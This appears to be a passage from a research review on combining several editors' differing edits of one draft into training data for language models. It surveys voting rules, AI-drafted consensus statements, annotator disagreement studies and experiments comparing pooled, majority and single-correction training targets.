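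In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues found more mixed results across three tasks with paid online workers. For 30 pictures, six workers took turns improving a description, and a vote after each attempt decided which version to pass on. Six others each wrote a description alone, and votes picked the best. For six invented companies, workers suggested names with or without seeing earlier suggestions. For 12 blurred passages, 16 workers tried to read the words with or without seeing the latest guesses.

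| Measure | Seeing earlier work | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Picture descriptions, average rating out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Company names, average rating out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Blurred words read correctly, choosing the most frequent guess | 65% | 62% |
| Blurred words read correctly, if someone could always pick the best guess | 71% | 76% |

The picture descriptions were significantly better when workers built on earlier ones, but mainly because they were longer, averaging 336 characters compared with 241. The difference disappeared after Little and colleagues controlled for length. Longer descriptions were useful in this task, which asked for facts, but a medicine leaflet would probably get worse if it grew with every edit.

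Neither difference on the blurred passages was statistically significant. One passage shows how successive work can go wrong. It began "Please do not touch anything in this house," but early workers guessed "Please do ask" and filled in other words that made some sense with it. After 16 workers, only 30% of the words were right, while several people working alone had read the passage almost perfectly. One worker complained about a different passage that the words already filled in made it hard to see anything else.

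Seeing earlier work also reduced variety. One worker suggested five names containing "chat" for an online chat company, and the next two workers used the word in all of theirs. People working alone used it in three of the 15 corresponding names. Names by people who had seen earlier suggestions were better on average, but for four of the six companies, the best name came from someone working alone.

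These results suggest that people who see one another's work catch more slips but also copy some mistakes. The early guesses carried no authority, so the pressure to conform would probably be greater if a junior editor had to overrule a senior one. Successive editing also makes untouched passages even harder to interpret, because editor 2 may also leave editor 1's change in place out of reluctance to contradict a colleague.

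Neither experiment tested discussion about a disputed passage. In both, later workers mostly saw what earlier ones had written without hearing their reasons, so the results don't measure the main advantage claimed for this view. Little and colleagues propose a compromise: several chains of workers start separately, and the best result goes through further rounds. For edited drafts, a simpler version would have each editor submit their changes before seeing anyone else's.

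### Proposing and voting on paragraphs

A larger community can't discuss every sentence together. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) proposes a procedure in which members can suggest a paragraph at any time, vote for or against any paragraph, and later change or withdraw their votes. A rule continually updates the document. Unlike a vote on finished edits, this lets someone who dislikes two rival paragraphs propose a third.

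Finanser and Talmon measure a member's satisfaction as the share of the paragraphs they voted on that turned out as they wanted. Let *N_a* be the number of paragraphs on which member *a* has voted. The relative majority rule gives each of that member's votes a weight of 1/*N_a*, and includes a paragraph *p* if

$$\sum_{a\ \text{for}\ p}\frac{1}{N_a}\ >\ \sum_{a\ \text{against}\ p}\frac{1}{N_a}$$

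Finanser and Talmon prove that a rule always maximises total satisfaction if and only if it is a relative majority rule. Total satisfaction is a sum over paragraphs, and including or excluding one paragraph doesn't affect the others' contributions. Choosing the side with more weight for each paragraph therefore produces the best document, and ties can go either way.

The weights give every editor the same total influence, but they also let an editor gain influence over one passage by not voting on anything else. Suppose editors 4 and 5 vote for all three leaflet edits, and another editor votes only against "with food". The two votes for "with food" weigh 1/3 each and the vote against it weighs 1, so the advice stays out despite a two-to-one majority. If the editor who opposed it had voted on all three edits, the vote against it would also weigh 1/3 and the advice would go in.

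Finanser and Talmon also want the document to eventually stop changing. They call a rule stable if, whatever has happened so far, some further series of votes would fix the text permanently. No relative majority rule is stable, because its result depends only on current votes, and members can always withdraw those and cast new ones that lead to a different document. Only relative majority rules always maximise satisfaction, so no rule can both do that and be stable.

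This is less of a problem for training than for a constitution, because a developer needs a fixed text only on the day training starts and can set a deadline. Finanser and Talmon call rules that stop counting at a certain point "harsh" and warn that members can abuse them. For example, if a rule counts only the first seven votes or proposals, one member can use up all seven before anyone else takes part.

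They also study gentler rules that demand more support as time passes. Let *x* be the share of votes in favour of a paragraph and *t* the number of votes and proposals made so far in the whole document. The paragraph's score is

$$x\,e^{-\alpha t(1-x)}$$

and it needs a score of at least 0.5 to be included. The constant α controls how quickly the rule becomes stricter. If α is 0.1, a paragraph with three votes for it and two against has a score of 0.6 at the start but only 0.32 after 16 votes and proposals. By then, a paragraph needs about 75% support, and after 50 it needs about 89%. A paragraph with unanimous support always keeps its score of 1. The drawback is that a paragraph can drop out although nobody has changed their mind about it.

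Finanser and Talmon tested dozens of rules in simulations, most of which had 20 simulated members and 300 votes and proposals. Rules that used only the current votes gave high satisfaction but kept changing the document. Harsh rules kept the document stable but gave low satisfaction. Under gentler rules, the document became more stable over time as satisfaction fell. In further tests, a language model played residents with different ages, education and views on climate policy. Satisfaction could be higher in longer runs. Larger groups were more satisfied, but their documents were less stable.

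Some of the stability came from leaving paragraphs out. When the simulated members had similar views, the final document had 5.3 paragraphs on average under rules that used only current votes, and 1.4 under rules that became gradually stricter. When members formed two opposing camps, the averages were 53.7 and 13.8. No people took part, so the simulations can't show whether members would write better paragraphs after seeing why earlier ones had failed. The model also treats paragraphs as separate and unordered, so a community could still approve two doses and a total that doesn't equal their sum.

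### Drafts written by a language model

A language model can take over the work of writing a compromise and leave people to judge it. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. The system then works in four steps:

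1. A language model writes several candidate statements for the group.
2. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a statement to show the group.
4. The members criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised one.

More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms while still following the majority. But the groups discussed political opinions, where a good statement is one that members can accept. Acceptance is not enough on factual questions, because a group can accept wrong advice about a medicine. The shift in opinions is also hard to interpret, because people may have been persuaded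 or may simply have gone along with a fluent text.

Generative social choice also starts from people's own statements. Finanser and Talmon describe it as combining surveys of people's preferences with statements written by a language model. The goal is a short list of statements that represents every large enough group with a shared view. Someone would still have to choose among those statements for a printed leaflet.

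The social network X uses a related system, Community Notes, to add context to posts that may mislead. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree in their ratings agree that it is helpful. In 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes, though people still decide which ones appear. For its newer jointly written notes, an AI program writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the program revises it. A model could similarly propose one text based on all the editors' changes to a draft, then revise it until the editors who had disagreed accepted it. Requiring support from both sides protects a minority better than majority voting does, but it can leave a correct note unpublished because one side dislikes it.

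These systems reduce the work of writing, but people still have to read and judge each version. In the picture-description experiment, Little and colleagues paid 12 cents for six attempts at a description and 25 cents for the votes to choose among them. Tarride, Faine and colleagues (2023), in *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations*, call quality control by people extremely effective but say it takes considerable time and effort. That effort rules out discussion for most of the edits developers collect, especially when the editors are users who never meet. Developers could save discussion for important texts and for passages where three-way merge reports a conflict, as long as someone also checks for problems like the tablet total.

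### Keeping the original edits

An agreed text doesn't record how the editors reached it. Suppose the leaflet's editors settle on 111. A model trained on that text alone can't learn that only two of them had originally made all three edits, or that one accepted "before you start" reluctantly. Pooled training requires the original shares, and training a model for each editor requires a record of who wrote what. If the agreement later turns out to be wrong, the developer would want to know whether anyone had objected.

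Wikipedia avoids this loss by keeping every edit, along with a short summary in which the editor can explain it. *I Beg to Differ* found that people use these summaries to clarify what they mean during discussions. A developer can do the same with little extra work by storing each editor's first version, their reasons and the agreed text.

The record is more useful if it distinguishes editors who agree with the final text from those who only accept it. After the discussion, each editor could privately say whether they prefer the final text, can accept it or oppose it. Keeping the answers private would reduce the pressure to conform.

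## Whether differing edits are mistakes, equally good wordings or conflicts of value

When two editors edit the same draft differently, one may have made a mistake, both may have written something good, or they may want different things from the text, which is a conflict of value. For example, one editor might write "safe for most adults" because patients should be warned, while another keeps "safe" because a warning might put people off a medicine they need. Neither editor has misread anything or would be content with the other's version.

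The six views assume different things about which of these is most common. The view that one text is right treats most differences as mistakes, while averaging makes most sense if all the texts are acceptable. Keeping the majority edits assumes that needed edits recur across editors, while mistakes and personal touches vary. Separate models and voting rules assume the differences reflect real preferences. Discussion helps most if editors overlooked something or didn't know one another's reasons.

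Scoring methods depend on similar assumptions. Klinger, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction*, compare four ways to score a correction against several human ones: take the best match, average the matches, give closer matches more weight, or pool the word sequences from all the human texts. The choice of method can change which correction ranks higher. Suppose a model writes the leaflet 100, and its score against each editor is the share of the three edits on which they agree. Its best-match score is 1 and its average is 0.47. The same scores for 110, which no editor wrote, are 0.67 and 0.53. Taking the best match therefore favours 100, on the assumption that matching one good text is enough, while averaging favours 110 because it counts every editor's text.

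### How many good corrections one sentence has

Choshen and Abend measured how much corrections vary on a task where taste should matter little. They took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from essays by learners of English, and collected 50 corrections of each from crowd workers in the United States. They told the workers to correct only what was necessary and not to improve the style.

Fifty corrections can't include every version people might write. Choshen and Abend therefore estimated the full range with a statistical method first developed to estimate how many variants a gene has, including undiscovered ones. The table gives the averages per sentence.

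| How often people write a given correction | Number of such corrections | Their share of everything people write |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of the time | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1% of the time | 8.72 | 58% |
| At least 0.1% of the time | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any frequency | 1,351.24 | 100% |

A typical sentence has one or two common corrections and very many rare ones. A quarter of the corrections people write are ones that fewer than one person in a thousand would produce. Even after 20 people have corrected a sentence, the next valid correction has only about a 50% chance of matching any of theirs.

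One of the sentences with the most varied edits was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." Fifty workers wrote 44 different versions of it, and only four of them wrote the most common one. The rare versions include "Other relatives may be at risk to have the same disease", which keeps the meaning, and one with the ungrammatical phrase "may have be prone to having".

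To find out whether rare corrections were usually mistakes, Choshen and Abend asked three annotators to judge whether each correction was valid. A correction's frequency made little difference to their judgments, and they judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time.

This is strong evidence against treating rarity as a sign of error. A developer who discarded rare corrections to clean the data would lose about seven good ones for every two bad ones removed. Methods such as RASA, which give more weight to people whose texts are close to everyone else's, could also underrate a careful editor who often finds an uncommon but correct wording.

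The annotators rejected 22% of the rarest corrections, so the result doesn't show that every edited text is good. The figure of 1,351 is also an extrapolation from 50 corrections per sentence. A rare text can consist entirely of common edits. If a sentence has five faulty places and four good repairs for each, the whole sentence has 1,024 good versions. Choshen and Abend used short sentences to limit this effect, but it probably still accounts for some of the rare corrections. Their finding is therefore a bigger problem for methods that compare whole texts than for methods that count single edits.

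Tasks that allow more rewriting produce even more versions that few people would write. When workers simplified 47 sentences, the estimate rose to 2,636 versions per sentence, and only about one sentence in eight had a version that at least 10% of people would write. Most edits to a leaflet or an email probably fall between grammar correction and simplification.

### Agreement on where a text needs work

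Editors agree much more about where to make a change than about what to write there. In *CLEME*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) studied 1,312 learner sentences that ten people had each corrected. They set one person's corrections aside, marked every place that at least one of the other nine had changed, and checked where that person's edits fell. Of 36,677 edits, 90.66% fell inside the marked places, 7.74% fell in text that all nine others had left alone, and 1.61% crossed the boundary of a marked place. The marked places covered about a fifth of the text, so edits placed at random would have landed there far less often.

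However, requiring only one editor out of nine is a weak test. If each of the nine had only a 23% chance of changing a given place, at least one would still change it about 90% of the time. The figure shows that editors seldom find a problem that nobody else would notice, but most of the others may still have left the same place alone.

Choshen and Abend's results look less favourable, partly because they used a stricter test. They calculated that a perfect corrector would change exactly the same words as one of ten human corrections 54% of the time, regardless of the new wording. Their test requires a single human correction to match at every place in the sentence, while Ye and colleagues allowed each edit to match any of the nine.

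Ye and colleagues suggest that the 7.74% may be unnecessary corrections, since nine people saw nothing to correct. Some may instead fix real errors that those nine people missed. Counting how many editors made a correction can't distinguish these two cases.

Professional writers show a similar pattern when they edit machine-written prose. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and other creative prose by three language models. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the passages they changed was 0.57, but it fell to 0.23 when passages counted as overlapping only if the writers gave the same reason for the edit, chosen from a list of seven such as cliché or poor sentence structure.

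Three writers edited a paragraph that described some numbers as "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called the phrase a cliché, but one shortened the passage to "The numbers stared back" and the other had the numbers "barreling over one another". The third called it unnecessary and deleted it. All three thought the phrase should go, but no replacement would have won a majority vote. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that both labels can be correct, because a cliché often tells readers what they could have worked out themselves.

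Twelve of the writers also ranked three versions of paragraphs they hadn't seen before, without knowing which was which: the original, one edited by a colleague and one edited by a language model. The colleague's version came first in 65% of 600 rankings, and the original came last in 60%. Agreement among the three people who ranked each set was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. So writers who would have edited a paragraph differently still tended to prefer a colleague's version to the original, which suggests that many of their differing edits were good alternatives. But a ranking doesn't show whether the writers found the top version acceptable.

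### Why people disagree about model outputs

Grammar correction leaves little room for conflicts of value, so better evidence comes from people who judge a language model's answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers identified likely causes for samples of these disagreements. A disagreement could have more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

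| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
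| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The figures support this, although the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers and agreed only moderately with one another. The disputes over safety and refusal look most like conflicts of value. They were common in one collection and rare in the other, so the share of value conflicts seems to depend heavily on what people ask the model to do.

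Ambiguous requests don't fit any of the three explanations well. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators, and note that these can interact. If nobody has told the leaflet's editors whether the readers are patients or nurses, their edits may differ because they pictured different readers. Clearer instructions would remove this difference before anyone had to vote on it.

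*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) reports a more direct check. Native speakers of six languages described what Reddit comments implied about people or groups, and annotators then sorted the apparent disagreements into errors, equally correct answers, subjective readings and fundamental disagreements. Exact agreement had ranged from 34% to 82%. After annotators corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, it was at least 72%. Fundamental disagreement never exceeded 9%, which is surprisingly low because we might expect frequent conflicts of value over toxic language. But the annotators were describing what a comment implied, and they might have disagreed more about whether to remove it.

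Taste can also be consistent enough for a model to learn. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares how seven readers judged stories. Some cared most about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy. Six of the seven had overall preferences that matched their ratings of one particular quality far better than random answers would have. The study can show that stable differences in taste exist, but seven readers are too few to establish how common they are.

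### Which disagreements discussion resolves

If people change their minds after hearing one another's reasons, the original difference was probably an oversight or a misunderstanding. The evidence is strongest for factual tasks. In *EDDA-Coordinata* (2026), a collection of historical geographic coordinates, annotators discussed 81 disputed positions. They chose one annotator's answer in 88.9% of cases and judged both wrong in the other 11.1%.

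*Beyond the Keyword* (2026) reports a similar review of 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety. On the 489 posts where two annotators disagreed, the reviewers sided with one annotator in 33.5%, with the other in 50.1% and with neither in 16.4%. They also changed 23.5% of the labels on which both annotators had agreed, so agreement did not reliably show that a label was correct. Both projects aimed to give every item one final answer, and a procedure that always does this will appear to resolve conflicts of taste as well as mistakes.

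Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let people say that a case had no answer. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks: deciding whether a product review was sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers who disagreed discussed the case in groups of two or three, then each chose a label or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

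The workers also said why they thought people disagreed. If everyone in a group blamed personal taste, the odds of resolving the case were about a ninth as high as if nobody did, which would reduce an even chance of resolution to about 10%. Blaming a vague definition or contradictory evidence cut the odds to slightly less than a quarter. These results fit the idea that discussion fixes oversights better than differences of taste. However, the workers named the causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. The sarcasm cases were also no harder to resolve than the factual ones, which is surprising if subjective tasks produce more lasting disagreement.

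Discussion improved accuracy on the factual cases with known answers. Workers who looked at the cases again without discussion didn't improve significantly, even when they could see how others had voted, although these comparison groups had only about 25 people each. Groups that started split two to one were no more likely than not to end with the original majority's answer, so votes taken before a discussion are a poor guide to what people will decide after it.

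Experts may be able to settle even more disagreements by discussing them. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists discuss 30 short recordings whose sleep stage they had disagreed on. They reached unanimous decisions on all 30, although they could have called a case irresolvable. These decisions agreed only weakly with the earlier majority vote, and hardly better than chance with one technologist's original answers. Some disputes had arisen because the technologists had scaled the display differently. Others concerned recordings that contained more than one stage, where the three may have just agreed on a convention. Unanimity after discussion therefore doesn't prove that there was a right answer beforehand.

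*Judgment Sieve* (2023) proposes sorting cases before anyone discusses them. People who are unsure because a case is ambiguous get more context, and only real disagreements go to discussion. The participants then write a guideline for similar future cases. For leaflets, they might agree to mention food whenever the official product information does, which would settle many later drafts.

### Asking editors about one another's texts

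A developer who has only the edits can't tell which kind of disagreement they contain. Yao and colleagues, whose data came from doctors and scribes editing notes in their ordinary work, acknowledge that nobody knows whether a user changed a note to fix an error or to suit a personal preference. They add that error corrections are better for improving the model itself, while preference edits are better for adapting it to one user.

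A practical test is to show each editor the other editors' texts and ask whether each is acceptable. The editors should submit their own versions first, as they would before a discussion. The texts should be anonymous, in random order, and include the unedited draft. Editors should also say which text they prefer, because someone can have a favourite and still accept the rest. For the leaflet, each of the five editors would judge three other texts and the draft, making 20 judgements in all.

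| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation | What it implies for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts all the edited texts and has no steady favourite | Equally good wordings | Train on all the texts, or choose any of them |
| Everyone accepts all the texts, but each editor keeps preferring the same style | Taste | Use separate models if each editor gets their own text; otherwise any accepted text will do |
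| Everyone rejects a text, including its author after seeing the others | A mistake | Correct or drop it, and estimate how reliable editors are |
| Everyone accepts the text with the most edits, and authors of shorter versions now reject their own | Oversights | Combine the edits, with a low threshold for votes |
| Groups reject each other's texts and still do so after hearing the reasons | A conflict of value | Use separate models where possible, or a voting rule chosen in advance |
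| Editors contradict their own earlier answers | Noise | Collect more answers before choosing a method |

The answers can also show which edit the editors disagree about. Suppose editor 2 accepts 100 but rejects 001 and 111. Both rejected texts contain edit C, which tells patients to ask a doctor before they start, so editor 2 probably objects to that advice. The editors could then discuss C alone. One document can contain several kinds of disagreement, and a developer can handle each passage differently instead of choosing one method for the whole dataset.

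None of the studies described here ran this test on people who had edited the same draft. Choshen and Abend asked other annotators whether corrections were valid, and Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers to rank versions. Schouten and colleagues came closest, but their annotators had labelled comments rather than rewritten them. The table is therefore a reasonable but untested reading of what the answers would mean.

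Editors in this test may accept a text out of politeness or without reading it closely. A developer could partly correct for this by adding a version with an obvious error, such as "ten tablets" for "one tablet", to see who is paying attention. Editors may also all accept the same false statement, so someone still has to check the facts.

Running the test on every draft would be expensive, but a random sample is enough to choose a method. If editors reject one another's texts in 30 of 100 sampled drafts, the share among all drafts is probably between about 21% and 39%.

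## Which target trains the better model

Even if the editors would accept all the edited texts, a developer still has to choose which to train on. To compare the possible targets, a developer can take a collection in which several people wrote a text for each item, train a separate copy of the same model on each target, and score each copy on items it hasn't seen. Few researchers have done this, and the best target often differs between collections.

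### Transcripts of council minutes

Tarride and colleagues compared the most targets, training a small handwriting-recognition model on six of them. They used handwritten minutes of the municipal council of Belfort, France, from 1790 to 1946. People transcribed 24,105 lines, and 37% of the lines had two human transcripts. Two handwriting-recognition programs each added another, so every line had three or four. RASA picks the transcript closest to an estimated consensus, and ROVER combines the transcripts by vote. The table gives errors per 100 characters and per 100 words on the test lines.

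| Target | Character errors | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript at random | 5.44 | 18.37 |
| RASA's choice | 4.95 | 17.17 |
| ROVER's composite | 4.95 | 17.08 |
| All human transcripts | 5.57 | 19.12 |
| All human and machine transcripts | 5.53 | 16.50 |
| All of these plus RASA's choice and ROVER's composite | 4.34 | 15.14 |

Pooling the human transcripts gave the worst result and pooling everything gave the best. The poor result is weak evidence against pooling, because few training lines had more than one human transcript. Tarride and colleagues put every line on which two people agreed closely into the validation and test sets. By their figures, at most about a fifth of the training lines had a second human transcript, and on those lines the two people differed on at least 5% of the characters. The extra transcripts therefore came from lines that people found hard to read.

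The winning pool includes all the variants but gives the consensus extra weight. RASA returns a transcript that is already in the pool, so adding its choice counts that transcript twice, and ROVER adds another text close to the consensus. Tarride and colleagues suggest instead that the model improved because the larger number of training words taught it more about the language.

The comparison doesn't directly measure how well each target prepares a model for lines that people read differently, because the test set contains only the 2,830 lines on which two people agreed exactly. Requiring agreement makes the answers reliable but favours short lines in clear handwriting. The model trained on all human transcripts made fewer word errors on the test lines (19.12%) than on its own training lines (23.85%), the reverse of what usually happens. When the researchers split the lines at random, the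 word error rate on the test set rose to 28.11%, although some of the counted errors were probably mistakes in the test transcripts.

### One correction or all of them

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Focus Is What You Need for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* that a model learns better from one correction per sentence than from several. In their example, a learner wrote two characters in a row that both mean "this". One correction deletes the first and the other deletes the second. A model that predicts the edit for each character independently may delete both or keep both, just as it could write "These tablets is" in the leaflet.

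Ye and colleagues took their training data from Lang-8, a website where volunteers correct learners' writing. About half of the 581,000 faulty sentences had more than one correction. They kept only the correction closest to the learner's sentence, measured by edit distance relative to the length of the two texts. This cut the training data almost by half and raised F0.5 from 39.60 to 40.55 on the development set of MuCGEC, whose corrections senior reviewers had checked.

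Liu and colleagues found the reverse with data from the same website. Their model scored 45.78 on the MuCGEC test set when they kept only the closest correction, 46.31 when they used every correction as a separate example, and 47.47 when they averaged the loss over each sentence's corrections. They also trained and tested models on FCGEC, a collection of sentences by native speakers with carefully made corrections. The table gives F0.5 for the models that write out a whole corrected sentence. Scores are comparable only within a column.

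| Target | Ye, development set | Ye, test set | Liu, MuCGEC test | Liu, FCGEC test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest correction | 40.55 | 41.09 | 45.78 | 54.37 |
| One correction at random | 39.27 | 41.15 | – | – |
| All, as separate examples | 39.60 | 41.34 | 46.31 | 55.79 |
| All, with averaged loss | – | – | 47.47 | 56.52 |
| Minimum loss | – | – | 46.60 | 56.68 |
| Averaged loss, then minimum loss | – | – | 47.00 | 57.22 |

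The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. On the test set, Ye and colleagues' own model did slightly worse with the closest correction than with all of them. But they had added a second collection in which almost none of the sentences have several corrections, so the choice of target could make less difference. Their other type of model, which predicts edits, did slightly better with the closest correction (40.65 to 40.04).

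Both studies also found that keeping only the closest correction raises precision and lowers recall. Precision rose by about two points in each, from 44.08 to 46.14 for Ye and colleagues and from 53.19 to 55.30 for Liu and colleagues, while recall fell by 0.9 points in the earlier study and 3.8 in the later one. F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall, so it rose for Ye and colleagues, but the larger drop in recall lowered it for Liu and colleagues. If precision and recall counted equally, the closest correction would lose its advantage on Ye and colleagues' development set, scoring 34.3 against 34.4 for keeping all corrections.

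Recall fell much further in the later study, and the reason is less clear. Liu and colleagues had cleaned the data more thoroughly, removing corrections whose length differed too much from the original and repairing faulty punctuation. Picking the closest correction may therefore have removed fewer bad corrections and more useful ones. The studies also used different training settings, which could also have affected recall. Neither paper tests these explanations.

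The idea that several corrections confuse a model has mixed support. Training on one random correction per sentence did worse than training on the full set in all four of Ye and colleagues' main comparisons, which covered two types of model and two sets of sentences. In a smaller experiment with 127,986 sentences, however, the edit-predicting model scored 31.45 with one random correction per sentence, 31.11 with two and 30.92 with three. Given the main results, the gain from keeping the closest correction probably came more from that correction being conservative than from having only one target.

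In that small experiment, going from one correction to three for the same sentences lowered the score by 0.53 points, while going from 127,986 sentences to 581,085, with one random correction each, raised it by 0.92. A developer with a fixed number of editors might therefore get a higher score of this kind by having them correct new drafts than by having several people correct the same one.

### Why minimum loss settles on one correction

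Liu and colleagues' minimum-loss method lets the model choose its own target. For a sentence *x* with corrections *y′*₁ to *y′_k*, the averaged and minimum losses are

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}-\log\pi(y'_r\mid x),\qquad L_{\min}=\min_{r}\bigl[-\log\pi(y'_r\mid x)\bigr]$$

At each step, minimum loss trains only on the correction to which the model already gives the highest probability. Suppose two editors add "with food" and "with a meal" to the leaflet, and the model gives their texts probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28. The losses are 1.20 and 1.27, so training uses "with food". If the probabilities then become 0.40 and 0.24, the losses are 0.92 and 1.43. The gap grows from 0.07 to 0.51, and the next step will almost certainly use "with food" again.

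With two corrections, the averaged loss is lowest, at 0.69, when each has a probability of one half. The minimum loss, by contrast, falls to zero when either correction has a probability of 1. It has two equally good end points, so a small difference at the start can decide which one the model reaches.

In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the model often stuck to whichever correction had the lowest loss when it first trained on the sentence. They wanted every correction to contribute before one gradually dominated, so they trained with averaged loss first and switched to minimum loss later. This schedule scored highest on the FCGEC test set, at 57.22, but averaged loss alone did better on MuCGEC.

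The quality of the training corrections probably explains the difference. From each training set, Liu and colleagues took 300 sentences for which the closest and minimum-loss corrections differed. Two of the researchers then judged the corrections without knowing which method had picked them.

| Result of the check | Lang-8 | FCGEC |
|---|---|---|
| Both corrections good | 86 | 221 |
| Only the closest correction good | 79 | 13 |
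| Only the minimum-loss correction good | 69 | 58 |
| Both corrections poor | 66 | 8 |

In the volunteers' data, the minimum-loss correction was good only 52% of the time and the closest one 55% of the time, so a method that selects a single correction will often select a bad one. Averaging reduces the damage because, when each correction fixes only some of the errors, one can fix what another misses. In the FCGEC data, the minimum-loss correction was good 93% of the time, so selecting it did little harm. The closest correction was good only 78% of the time, mostly because it left errors in place.

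For edited drafts, this suggests averaging the edits when editors are hurried or careless, and letting the model converge on one text when an expert has checked every edit. The evidence comes from two training sets and differences of about a point, so a developer should test this before relying on it.

### Larger language models

The Belfort study and both Chinese studies predate 2025 and used models that are small by current standards. No published study appears to have trained a large language model on several people's edits of the same draft and compared the possible targets. Some recent studies are similar but use several human translations, answers or next words for each item instead of edits.

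In *Learning from Many Voices* (2024, since revised), Wu, Wieting and Smith trained three models on either one or all of the English translations of each paragraph in novels that several literary translators had translated. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how much a model's word sequences overlap with those in human translations.

| Model | French, one | French, several | Russian, one | Russian, several |
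|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | 41.4 | 44.3 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| OpusMT | 33.5 | 35.2 | 25.6 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28.8 | 26.8 | 23.6 | 24.6 |

The two smaller models gained in both languages. Gemma, the only large language model of the three, lost two points in French and gained one in Russian. Wu and colleagues had the resources for only a lightweight form of fine-tuning on Gemma, and it mostly did worse than the much smaller mT5, so its results are weak evidence of how a well-trained large model would perform.

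Using several translations also more than doubled the number of training examples. To check whether quantity alone explained the gain, Wu and colleagues replaced the extra human translations with paraphrases by language models. The best paraphrases brought mT5 to 42.0 in French, compared with 44.3 for the human translations. Professional translators preferred the output of the model trained on human translations in 50.4% of comparisons and that of the model trained on paraphrases in 32.1%. So the human translations varied in some useful way that the paraphrases didn't reproduce.

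*Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) compared pooling with a majority vote on single words. About 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in short passages. The researchers trained models on all the guesses, on the most common guess, or on the word in the original passage. They measured how far each model's predictions were from people's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two random halves of the human guesses were 0.443 apart, which is roughly the best a model could achieve.

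For Mistral 7B, the distance fell from 0.812 before training to 0.563 after training on the most common guess and 0.499 after training on all the guesses. The majority target therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement that pooling gave, even though this measure favours pooling by design. For GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, the two targets gave almost equal distances, 0.556 and 0.550. Pooling also made Mistral less accurate on factual questions, where variety doesn't help.

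Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, studied the choice between imitating people and pleasing them. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions from Reddit and StackExchange, where people had both written the answers and voted on them. The share of training weight for answer *i* was

$$q_\lambda(y_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

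where *s_i* is the answer's popularity relative to other answers to the same question. When λ is 0, every answer counts equally, as in pooled training. Suppose three answers have scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. With λ at 1, their shares are 0.72, 0.21 and 0.06.

Equal weights gave the best fit to human answers that the models hadn't seen. The fit got worse as the weights became more unequal, whether they favoured popular or unpopular answers. But favouring popular answers made the models better at predicting which answers people would prefer. Randomly shuffling the same weights reduced the fit at least as much, without improving these predictions.

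The best target may therefore depend on the developer's aim, even for one group of people and one set of texts. Equal weights suit a developer who wants leaflets like those the editors would write, while votes suit one who wants leaflets the editors would choose. However, this study used independent answers to a question. The difference between the two aims could be smaller for edits of one draft, because they share most of their words.

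A developer could also give the model several texts as input and train it to merge them. *From Drafts to Answers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports some success with this method, but language models wrote both the drafts and the merged answers, so the results don't show how well it would handle people's conflicting edits.

### Dropping the items people disagree about

Training only on drafts where the editors mostly agree may produce a worse model. Tarride and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on ROVER's composites, scoring each line by how closely its transcripts matched. Keeping the 76% of lines with at least 90% agreement raised the word error rate slightly, from 17.08% to 17.38%. Keeping half the lines raised it to 21.13%, and keeping 29% raised it to 23.48%.

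The models trained on data from these stricter filters did worse, even though the test set should have favoured them because it contained only lines with perfect agreement. The filters removed a lot of data, and probably the hardest lines. Tarride and colleagues mention both explanations but didn't train on random subsets of the same size, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

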